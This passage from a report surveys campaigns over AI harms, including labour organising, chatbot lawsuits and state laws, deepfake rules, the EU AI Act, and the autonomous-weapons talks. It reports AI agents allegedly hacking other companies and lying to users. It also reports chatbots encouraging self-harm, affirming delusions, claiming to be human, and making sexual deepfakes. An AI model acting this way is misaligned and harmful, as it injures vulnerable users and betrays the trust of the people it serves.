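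The database's total of 107 is probably too low even for the arts. *Mapping worker-led AI governance in the global cultural industries* (2026) reports that hundreds of cultural workers' organisations mobilised over generative AI between 2022 and early 2026. The database also omits nurses, office staff and the people who label training data, because it covers only arts, culture and media. It counts organisations, so a union that won a contract and a collective that published a statement count equally.

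Grohmann argues that control over AI depends on workers' economic, institutional and "discursive" power, the last meaning their ability to win a public argument. The case studies fit that account. New York's nurses could disrupt hospitals, had a union with bargaining rights, and could speak credibly about patients' safety. Data workers have a good public argument but much less economic and institutional power.

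Famous cases can show how a particular campaign won, but they are a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed, because failed proposals rarely make the news. For example, we know that Montefiore agreed to its AI clauses only after a strike, but not how many unions asked for the same clauses and got nothing. A list of AI clauses in union contracts has the same bias, since it contains only clauses that employers accepted.

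Some failures are documented. In Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bargaining document, the university rejects a union's proposed AI clause and keeps the right to use AI "in its sole discretion". The union may raise concerns at an existing committee. In Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, a newsroom manager in the Philippines, who is also a director of the national journalists' union, says most newsrooms there promise to use AI responsibly but none promises not to replace journalists with it.

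Nobody appears to have compiled a list of all the contract talks in which a union raised AI, including those where it dropped the subject to get a better pay rise. Researchers would need such a list to estimate a success rate.

### Workers with little to withhold

Most office workers in the United States and Britain have no union to negotiate an AI clause for them. They can object individually, but that is risky when managers treat enthusiasm for AI as part of the job. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that the consulting firm Accenture told staff to embrace AI if they wanted a chance of promotion. It also cites research on more than 1,000 employees, which found that those who used AI most were the most anxious about its effects and most inclined to resist it. If office workers resist by quietly ignoring a tool, no tracker will record it, and they gain no protection when the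 company cuts jobs. Huck reports that Microsoft recently offered buyouts to 60,000 employees, and without a union each of them has to decide alone whether to accept.

Freelancers also risk losing any client who dislikes their terms. In the United States, competition law generally prevents independent contractors from agreeing on prices, though employees may bargain over pay through a union. Hollywood's writers avoid this restriction because the studios employ them, even when a job lasts only weeks. In the Philippines, the national journalists' union can campaign, but only unions at individual employers can bargain, and there are few of those.

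People who are never hired have even less power, because they have no job to walk out of and usually can't tell whether AI was the reason for a rejection. Huck cites a survey in which 35 per cent of graduates thought AI threatened their career prospects, but these graduates have no common employer to negotiate with. Existing unions may not help much either, since a ban on layoffs protects current members while the number of openings shrinks. SAG-AFTRA's rule on artificial performers is an unusual exception that lets the union claim damages for a part no human was hired to play.

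Data workers struggle to put pressure on companies because the companies can move the work. The people Kenya's Data Labelers Association speaks for could in principle stop producing the labels AI companies need, but much of the work is online piecework that someone in another country could do the next day. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya at short notice. Workers can also lose their jobs for organising. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama, says he was dismissed in 2019 for trying to form a union, which Sama disputes.

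The association has used publicity instead. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network, it was among the groups that warned in early 2026 that African labellers might be unknowingly helping to train surveillance systems. Such warnings can embarrass a company that sells to the public, but they put less pressure on a subcontractor most people have never heard of, and the labellers may not know who the final customer is.

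Workers have begun to organise across borders in response. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) points to the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, which brings together people who review harmful posts for technology companies. If moderators in several countries made the same demands, a company would gain less by leaving any one country. The alliance would need members wherever the company might move next, including countries where joining a union is more dangerous than in Kenya.

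## Court cases and laws won by parents and deepfake survivors

Parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots have sued and told legislators what happened, as have survivors of sexual deepfakes. Both groups have won laws unusually quickly. By September 2026, 12 US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, less than two years after the best-known lawsuit over a death.

A companion chatbot is an AI system that can keep up a relationship with its user over many conversations, as a friend, partner or confidant. California's legal definition covers apps built for that purpose and can also cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

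### From a death in Florida to a settlement

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for creating and talking to AI characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbots had sexually groomed him and that the app did too little when he mentioned harming himself.

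Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as free speech. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later California bill, records that the judge rejected this defence and let Garcia proceed under product-liability law. This meant she could argue that the company had designed a dangerous product. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case ended before a jury could decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

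In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the two sides had 90 days to finalise Garcia's settlement or reopen the case. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, found no publicly available terms, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies paid or what they promised.

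Character.AI had made its biggest change months earlier, when it stopped under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. By then it had faced a year of lawsuits, a Senate hearing and a new California law, any of which could have prompted the change.

Court records also leave out families whose cases never reach a courtroom. A Texas mother who testified to the Senate as Jane Doe said Garcia's example gave her the courage to sue over her son's self-harm. Character.AI then forced her into private arbitration by citing terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counts at least 75 US lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms, but far more families probably have complaints.

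### Parents and organisations

Garcia and Doe testified on 16 September 2025 alongside Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died that April after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Raine said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had (Senate Committee on the Judiciary, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025).

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a child-safety non-profit, then argued that such cases weren't isolated. His organisation and Stanford Medicine had tested chatbots using accounts that posed as teenagers. Even when these accounts made obvious references to suicide, Meta's chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one conversation in five. Researchers wrote the prompts, so the tests can't measure how often real teenagers get a dangerous answer, but they show that the failures were easy to reproduce.

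The families relied on several organisations with different skills.

| Organisation | Main role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social Media Victims Law Center | Represents families in court | Character.AI settlements |
| Tech Justice Law Project | Brings lawsuits and supports bills | Suits against OpenAI in November 2025 |
| Common Sense Media | Tests products and sponsors bills | California's AB 1064 |
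| Encode, formerly Encode Justice | Lobbies for stronger bills | Backed SB 1119 but wanted it strengthened |
| ParentsTogether | Mobilises parents | Call for app stores to drop Grok |
| Tech Oversight California | Monitors bills for industry changes | Withdrew support from SB 243 |

A Senate committee later approved the GUARD Act, a bill to regulate chatbots, with no votes against. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* credits the families' testimony. Congress had still not passed a law on chatbots a year after the hearing, so the parents' main victories have been in the states.

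### How California's laws changed

Garcia also campaigned for SB 243, California's first companion-chatbot law. She held a press conference with its author, Senator Steve Padilla, and testified at several hearings, according to his office. After Adam Raine's death became public, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the need for safeguards.

The state Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 5 in June 2025, and the Assembly passed it by 59 to 1 in September, after the Raines had sued OpenAI. The Assembly's near-unanimous vote is not clear evidence that the family's story swayed legislators, because the two chambers have different members and voted on different versions of the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) says that the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the requirements, which would have made the bill easier to support.

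Three days before the Assembly vote, Tech Oversight California withdrew its support for SB 243. Its director objected in *SB 243 Remove Support* (Haworth, 2025) that the amendments had removed independent audits and exempted video games and smart speakers. Some protections would apply only if a company actually knew that a user was a child, and she thought companies could easily avoid knowing. She also warned that other states might copy the weakened bill. OPB reports that bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington did largely follow California's, and that some laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots.

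The clearest evidence of influence on SB 243 points to industry. TechNet, a trade association, later told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that legislators had removed the audit requirement "following industry engagement". Testimony, letters and lists of supporters show that campaigners took part, but not whether their arguments changed any votes.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexual conversations with them. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Newsom promised to work on another bill.

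Common Sense Media then planned to put the question to voters. OpenAI had a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two organizations combined their proposals, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Other child-safety groups said the joint measure offered too little protection, as LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports. The partners dropped it, but legislators used its framework for their next bill, SB 1119.

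Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long children can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. A July draft set the limits at one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and restored the independent audits.

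OpenAI supported the law, although its lobbyists had fought AB 1064 a year earlier. The threat of a ballot measure may have pushed the company to accept rules it would otherwise have resisted. It also gave OpenAI a chance to help write them, as the other child-safety groups had feared.

Elsewhere, companion-chatbot laws were in force in New York and Hawaii by September 2026, and nine more states' laws will take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). In October, New York also enacted a ban on certain "unsafe" chatbot behaviour with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills that year (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026), so most have probably failed or stalled.

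### State attorneys general against OpenAI

State attorneys general have more money and legal power than a bereaved family. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks.

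Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, whereas 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta over its social networks. Concern about chatbots is wider than the list of plaintiffs suggests, though, since 42 attorneys general signed a letter in December 2025 asking AI companies for better safeguards.

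OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It admitted that no system could be perfect and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the complaints may predate it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Common Sense Media tested the new version and said some of its protections didn't work as intended.

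The suits also go beyond child safety. The states accuse OpenAI of creating AI agents that hacked other companies and lied to users, and Idaho mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in its complaint. OpenAI said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident in which one of its agents broke into another AI company. In September, Florida asked its court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. This request is closer to what campaigners against loss of control want than to anything in the companion-chatbot laws.

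If a court granted Florida's request, a case about children could restrict frontier AI more than any march for a pause has. It would be hard to tell which campaigners deserved the credit, because legal complaints rarely show who persuaded the attorney general to sue.

### The Grok scandal

The campaign against sexual deepfakes reached a turning point in early 2026, when users of X, Elon Musk's social network, asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. X eventually restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Critics said people could still make abusive images if they paid.

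Women's and parents' organisations, including UltraViolet, the National Organization for Women and ParentsTogether, called on Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. In the United States, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Paris Hilton, both targets of sexual deepfakes, campaigned for new laws. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti went on British television to discuss the scandal, although his group mainly works on extinction risk.

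Governments responded within weeks. The table draws mainly on the Contentious Politics of AI Network's running summary.

| Place | Response |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Investigations by the media and data-protection regulators; plans to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act and require removal of abusive images within 48 hours |
| European Union | Investigation of Grok; separate action by France, where police raided X's offices, and Spain |
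| India | Removal of unlawful AI content within three hours |
| United States | Investigation by California; lawsuits against xAI by Baltimore and by children |
| Indonesia | A ban on Grok, later lifted with conditions |

Outrage over Grok seems to have sped up work on these measures that survivors and officials had already started. British campaigners, including the End Violence Against Women Coalition, had won a law in 2025 against creating sexual deepfakes of adults, but ministers hadn't brought the offence into force when the scandal broke. The US Congress had passed the Take It Down Act the same year, after teenage survivors campaigned for it. The act makes publishing such images a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them once a victim complains. India had been consulting on deepfake rules since October 2025.

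Survivors had also linked their cause to chatbots before the scandal. Omny Miranda Martone, a deepfake survivor who founded the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, submitted written evidence to the hearing where Garcia and Raine spoke. Martone (2025), in *Testimony of Omny Miranda Martone*, called the issue "deeply personal".

### India's three-hour deadline

India's rule requires platforms to label deepfakes. It also bans sexual images made without consent, deceptive impersonations and synthetic content tied to serious crimes. According to CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, digital-rights groups object to the deadline, arguing that platforms will rely more on automated removal and people will become afraid to speak freely.

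Their concern follows from the platforms' incentives. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving up an unlawful image costs a platform $99 in penalties, while deleting a lawful one costs it $1 in lost goodwill. On average, the platform then saves money by deleting any image with more than a 1 per cent chance of being unlawful. A moderator with more time could ask whether the person in the picture consented, or notice that a supposed deepfake is satire, but a busy platform with three hours to act will often delete the image without checking.

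But survivors have good reason to want a short deadline, because other users can copy an image thousands of times in a day. Britain's 48-hour deadline gives platforms more time to check a report, but it also gives users more time to copy the image. A rule could set the shortest deadline for intimate images and allow more time for political impersonations, because deleting those by mistake does more damage to public debate.

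### Why these campaigns moved quickly

Senator Richard Durbin told the Senate Committee on the Judiciary that online child safety was one of the few issues on which its most conservative and most liberal members had voted together. He attributed this to "real people" describing their family tragedies, which made a distant issue feel close to parents and grandparents. Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer could be named and pictured, and their parents could speak for them. It is also hard for a company to blame a 14-year-old for using an app it had marketed as suitable for children of 12.

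Their families also had written evidence, because the chatbot kept a transcript and parents could quote the words their child had read. Deepfake survivors have the image, though using it as evidence may mean showing it to more people. People whom an algorithm rejects for a job or a benefit rarely have comparable evidence.

Both groups had existing movements to build on. Child-safety organisations already had lawyers, researchers and contacts in state legislatures from their campaigns against social media. They could also point to a recent success. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement, which ended a trial over teenage social-media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state.

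When legislators want to be seen to act, moving quickly can produce a weak bill that lets them tell grieving parents they have done something. Haworth feared that SB 243 would give families "a false sense of protection". Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died in 2023 after using Character.AI, has worked with Colorado legislators on a chatbot law. Parents like her have to follow amendments as closely as the industry does, but few have the time or training.

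### People these laws protect less

Adults can develop delusions after long conversations with chatbots that agree with whatever they say. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week may show signs of mental-health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, and doctors have stopped short of saying that chatbots cause psychosis. Even so, the number is large enough that leaving adults out of laws aimed at children is a serious omission.

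SB 243's suicide-prevention rules cover users of any age, but most of SB 1119's protections are only for children. Oakland Privacy, a local civil-liberties group, asked legislators to extend those protections to everyone. Adults and their families have sued, including the relatives of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide after forming a relationship with Google's Gemini. Google replied that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. Lawsuits over harm to adults are harder to bring, because a company can argue that the person chose to keep talking to the chatbot, and someone in the middle of a delusion may not think anything is wrong.

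Older people have a similar problem. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old with cognitive impairment, died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. The July draft of SB 1119 barred chatbots from claiming to be human only when they were talking to children. For adults, SB 243 requires a notice only if a "reasonable person" would mistake the chatbot for a human, a test that doesn't suit someone with dementia. None of the organisations listed as supporting SB 1119 mainly represents older people. That is understandable for a children's bill, but it leaves nobody to ask for equivalent protection for older people.

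Many deepfake survivors live in countries that have no specific law against the images, or where police don't enforce one. Global pressure can help them when a company changes its product everywhere, as X partly did. A national ban on Grok, like Indonesia's, protects them less, because people abroad can still make and post the images. Survivors may have to ask a foreign platform for help under its own rules, with no regulator at home to make it respond.

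## Case studies of rights and disarmament campaigns

Unlike the parents who sued chatbot companies, people misidentified by a police camera or flagged by a benefits office as possible fraudsters may never learn that software was involved, and the authority that could tell them is the one using it. Professional organisations that employ lawyers, researchers and lobbyists therefore do most of the campaigning on these harms. They also do most of the campaigning on military AI, because the people it endangers often live far from the companies and governments responsible.

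### The European coalition on the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts extra duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and policing. While the EU was drafting it, 115 organisations signed a statement asking for stronger protection of fundamental rights. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, ten of them wrote the statement, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, and PICUM, which works for undocumented migrants.

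By July 2023 the coalition had 150 members. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People’s Rights* (2023) reproduces their demands, and Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) presents the coalition's assessment of the final law.

| Demand | What the 2024 law did |
|---|---|
| Ban live face recognition and similar identification in public, with no exceptions | Banned it for police in principle, with exceptions |
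| Ban the same identification from recorded footage | Allowed it, with safeguards the coalition considers weak |
| Ban predictive policing | Banned only some forms |
| Ban emotion recognition | Banned it at work and in education, but not for police or border authorities |
| Ban AI that profiles migrants or helps to stop them travelling | No ban |
| Make users of high-risk AI assess its effects on rights and consult those affected | Required many of them to do an assessment, but not to consult anyone |
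| List high-risk systems in a public database | Required public bodies to register, but put police and migration systems in a closed section |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Exempted national security, defence and the military |

The coalition did better against companies and ordinary public services than against interior and defence ministries. One reason is that national governments help to write EU law, and their police and border guards wanted to use these systems. The governments had added the national-security exemption. Migrants also have few votes to use against a minister. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Chris Jones, director of the monitoring group Statewatch, said that the law "fits into a much older story" of EU governments and agencies violating the rights of migrants and refugees.

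Amnesty's verdict is harsh partly because Amnesty compares the law with everything the coalition wanted. Campaigners often ask for more than they expect to get, and a ban on emotion recognition at work is valuable to employees even if police can still use it. The coalition also says it persuaded lawmakers to require the rights assessments and to make public bodies register the systems they use. Its complaint about face recognition is more serious, because it argues that by listing the cases in which police may scan crowds live, the EU has for the first time given them a legal way to do so.

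The law also leaves out some people outside Europe. A European company may still export an AI system that it could not legally sell at home, and few people in the importing country had any say in the negotiations.

After the vote, campaigners moved to national parliaments, because police need a national law before they can use the exceptions. Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* urges supporters to keep the loopholes out of those laws, and EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) explains how. In an early success, Italy's parliament suspended most face recognition in public places in 2021, with exceptions for the police, and later extended the suspension to the end of 2025. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy had switched on live face recognition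 by October 2026.

### Delaying and weakening the law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to "simplify" the AI Act before most of it applied. EDRi asked the European Parliament to reject the resulting deal, known as the AI Omnibus, but it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

The biggest change delays most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. ECNL, a legal non-profit in the coalition, points out in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that a system already on the market by then will be exempt unless its maker changes it substantially. A company with a doubtful product therefore has a reason to sell it before the deadline and avoid substantial changes afterwards.

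Campaigners saved part of the AI Act's public database. Under the Act, a company can escape most of the duties by deciding that its system isn't really high-risk, but it has to register that decision. The Commission wanted to drop the registration. Parliament and the member governments refused, which ECNL counts as a win for civil society, though the two institutions may have had their own reasons. They also agreed to remove the company's justification and the countries where the system is in use from the entry. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that campaigners will find it hard to follow a system from one country to another.

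The same law banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child-abuse images, after survivors of deepfakes had been asking for a ban. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* calls these harms "real and severe" but objects that the ban drew attention away from the delays. It also objects that emotion recognition against migrants remained legal. People crossing borders had been asking for a ban as well.

The coalition also had little access when it mattered. ECNL says the Commission invited mainly businesses to its preparatory meetings and had not yet set up the Advisory Forum that the AI Act requires. The forum now exists, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, as one of two co-chairs. She will be able to advise on how officials apply the law, including on a draft form for the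 rights assessments, but the delay has already taken effect.

Groups worried about loss of control have also campaigned on the same law. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and two other organisations ask EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on frontier AI. The organisations object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. EDRi's objection to self-assessed risk is very similar, so the two camps could plausibly campaign together for inspectors, even if they disagree about which harms are most urgent.

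### Brazil's unfinished bill

In 2021, Brazil's lower house approved a short AI bill that left companies largely to regulate themselves. A researcher interviewed by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society organisations, said industry strongly favoured it. Digital-rights groups, many of them in the coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, campaigned against it. The Senate then asked a commission of legal experts for a new text, which became Bill 2338/2023.

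Brazil's new AI bill sorts AI by risk, as the EU does, and gives people the right to an explanation of automated decisions and to challenge them. The Senate passed it in December 2024. The bill allowed police to use live face recognition in several situations, so Brazilian campaigners lost on much the same point as European ones.

CIVICUS credits civil society with defeating the light-touch approach, though the commission and senators also deserve some credit, and the EU's example probably made a stricter law seem normal. But by May 2026 the lower house had still not approved the bill, and companies were pressing lawmakers harder. Groups that succeed in stopping a bad bill may still fail to get a better one passed, because delay suits an industry that would rather have no law.

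### Counting cameras in Brazil and India

Some organisations track where governments are already using face recognition while they wait for laws. O Panóptico, a Brazilian monitoring initiative, had found 535 face recognition projects in public spaces by 4 April 2026. CIVICUS's *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society* reports that these could be monitoring more than 97 million people, nearly half of Brazil's population. This is an estimate of how many people the systems could reach, not how many faces police have checked against a list.

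India's equivalent is the Panoptic Tracker, run by the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group. Trackers like these begin with public traces of a project, such as a tender for cameras, a contract in an official gazette, or a police chief promoting the system in a local newspaper. Researchers then file freedom-of-information requests to learn which company supplied the system, what it cost and what the police do with a match. In 2022 the foundation learned this way that Delhi's police treated a similarity score of 80 per cent as a positive match, a threshold nobody could have challenged without knowing it.

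The method works less well where officials don't answer. Argentina's government set up an AI unit for security in 2024, and several organisations asked how it monitors social media. Juan Manuel García, an Argentine consultant, told CIVICUS that they got no reply. Officials can also exaggerate. Disha Verma, of the Tech Global Institute, said Indian authorities call almost everything AI, including what turned out to be a thermal camera. A tracker can therefore miss secret systems and include some that are less sophisticated than advertised. It will also find more projects where researchers look hardest, so Brazil's count of 535 projects is a minimum and can't be used to rank the country against others without a tracker.

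Brazil's data-protection law doesn't apply to public safety, so O Panóptico has few rules to hold the police to. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, told CIVICUS that mayors sign contracts for these systems without consulting anyone, and that the systems have misidentified several people, especially people of colour. A list of projects can't stop any of this by itself, but it gives journalists a story in each city and shows councillors what their neighbours have bought.

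A tracker is most useful when campaigners can use its findings in court. In India, police in Hyderabad photographed the activist S. Q. Masood in the street. The Internet Freedom Foundation supported his legal challenge to the state's use of face recognition, and in January 2022 the court asked the state government to respond. In Brazil, the consumer group Idec sued a São Paulo metro operator whose advertising screens estimated passengers' age, sex and emotions. It sued under consumer law, which has no exemption for the metro, and won damages in 2021.

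Governments could keep such lists themselves. CIVICUS cites a campaign by the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan that won a commitment to a public AI register. Such a register would save researchers years of information requests, provided it had to include police use of AI.

### Welfare, policing and borders in court

European rights organisations have had some of their clearest successes in lawsuits against public authorities.

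| System | Who challenged it | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Dutch software for flagging possible welfare fraud | Rights groups, a trade union and two writers | A court ruled in 2020 that it violated privacy | The government stopped using it; parliament later passed a wider data-sharing law |
| British software for sorting visa applications | A migrants' charity and Foxglove, a legal non-profit | The government withdrew it in 2020, before a hearing | Officials promised a redesigned system |
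| Live face recognition in South Wales | Ed Bridges, a resident, with the rights group Liberty | The Court of Appeal ruled its use unlawful in 2020 | Police resumed in 2022 under new rules |
| Police data analysis in the German states of Hesse and Hamburg | The Society for Civil Rights, a legal non-profit | The Constitutional Court struck down both states' rules in 2023 | Hesse rewrote its law and kept its software, made by Palantir |

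The last column is less encouraging than the third because judges mostly objected to vague rules or missing safeguards, not to the technology itself, so governments could often rewrite the rules and continue using it. The new rules can still protect people. South Wales Police had left too much to individual officers' discretion, including whom to put on a watchlist, and the judgment required the force to be more specific.

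These cases depended on claimants having the right to bring them. Bridges saw a police van parked in front of him and knew it had probably scanned his face. Most people scored by an algorithm have no such clue. The coalition asked for the AI Act to let public-interest organisations complain without first finding a victim, but did not get this right. European AI & Society Fund's *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society* recommends that funders pay for litigation and evidence-gathering, but funding can't give organisations the right to complain.

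Campaigns on the use of AI at borders face the greatest obstacles. Authorities in many countries use AI to estimate how risky a traveller is. CIVICUS cites a Swiss company that sold Kenya a border system with automated profiling. A person refused entry is usually outside the country whose courts could hear the case, and may fear that complaining would harm their next application. Police sometimes back down without a lawsuit. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that Essex Police paused face recognition in early 2026 over racial bias.

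### A treaty on killer robots

In 2013, Stop Killer Robots sought a blanket ban on autonomous weapons. It now wants a treaty that would ban those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and would regulate the rest. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could therefore remain legal if its operators had proper control over where and when it fires.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 its 128 member states met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, but did not agree to do so. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave a group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and left open whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United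 States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

Most governments sided with the campaigners, who counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's worldwide figure of 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The two figures are compatible because many countries don't belong to the convention. But the convention works by consensus, so one determined opponent can block an agreement even if all 98 states back it.

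The Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting called the outcome a "significant step forward", since the experts now have a text to write, but the campaign called it a diluted mandate. Which of them is right depends on whether Russia and the United States accept a binding text in 2028, and neither has given any sign that it will.

The campaign against autonomous weapons could stop seeking consensus and pursue a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as supporters of the landmine and cluster-munition bans did when they faced the same obstacle. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, backed further talks on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, so willing states could probably agree on a treaty fairly quickly. The treaty would not bind the countries building most of the weapons. The landmine ban made mines harder to justify even in countries that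 never joined, but that effect can fade. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the ban in 2025 because they feared Russia.

### The case for military AI

Russia told the Geneva conference that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and has argued that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against national defence. The United States prefers voluntary rules, and its officials argued in earlier talks that AI can spare civilians by making attacks more precise. Autonomy is also useful in Ukraine, because a drone that can find its own target still works after the enemy jams its radio link. Any government that expects to face such drones will hesitate to give up its own.

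Campaigners reply that the laws of war assume a person is making the judgement. A commander has to decide whether an attack's military value justifies the likely civilian deaths, and can go to prison for getting it badly wrong. If a machine chooses the target, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that without action, civilians will be "dangerously exposed".

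The argument that AI makes strikes more precise needs a better answer than it often gets, because a weapon that really did kill fewer civilians would be hard to oppose on humanitarian grounds. The best reply is that armies may also carry out more strikes. If AI halves the civilian deaths per strike but lets an army carry out ten times as many, five times as many civilians die. This is hypothetical, and it depends on how armies use the time and money they save.

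A treaty limited to fully autonomous weapons would not cover much of the AI used to choose targets, though the campaign's leaders do mention this use. Israel's Lavender software, for example, rated people in Gaza by their suspected links to armed groups so that the army could treat them as targets. Because a person approves each attack, governments can say that the weapon is under human control, even if the approval takes seconds. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, asks what the Geneva talks mean for "algorithmic warfare" of this sort.

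### From Project Maven to Palantir

Employees can object to military AI without waiting for a treaty. In 2018, about 4,000 Google workers signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons.

Neither result lasted. The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, the most important of which became Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. Employees had also lost some of their influence by then. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Technology companies were competing for engineers in 2018, but by 2024 many were cutting staff.

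Protest at Microsoft had more effect. In September 2025 the company cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Workers had been protesting for more than a year, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them. The published evidence probably made the difference, because it let Microsoft act on a breach of its own terms without conceding that the protesters were right about the whole contract. Leaks can supply such evidence. The Contentious Politics of AI Network mentions a former Google employee who alleged in early 2026 that the company had helped an Israeli military contractor with AI.

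Palantir is harder to influence from inside, since people who join it know that it works for armies and immigration police. Its opponents therefore put pressure on its customers. In Britain, health workers and Foxglove have campaigned against its £330 million contract to manage National Health Service data, and MPs have urged the government to halt a later contract. The Contentious Politics of AI Network attributes repeated Swiss refusals to hire Palantir to its "toxic reputation", but the Swiss army was worried that the US government might gain access to its data. The French company Capgemini dropped a contract with the US immigration agency ICE after pressure from French officials.

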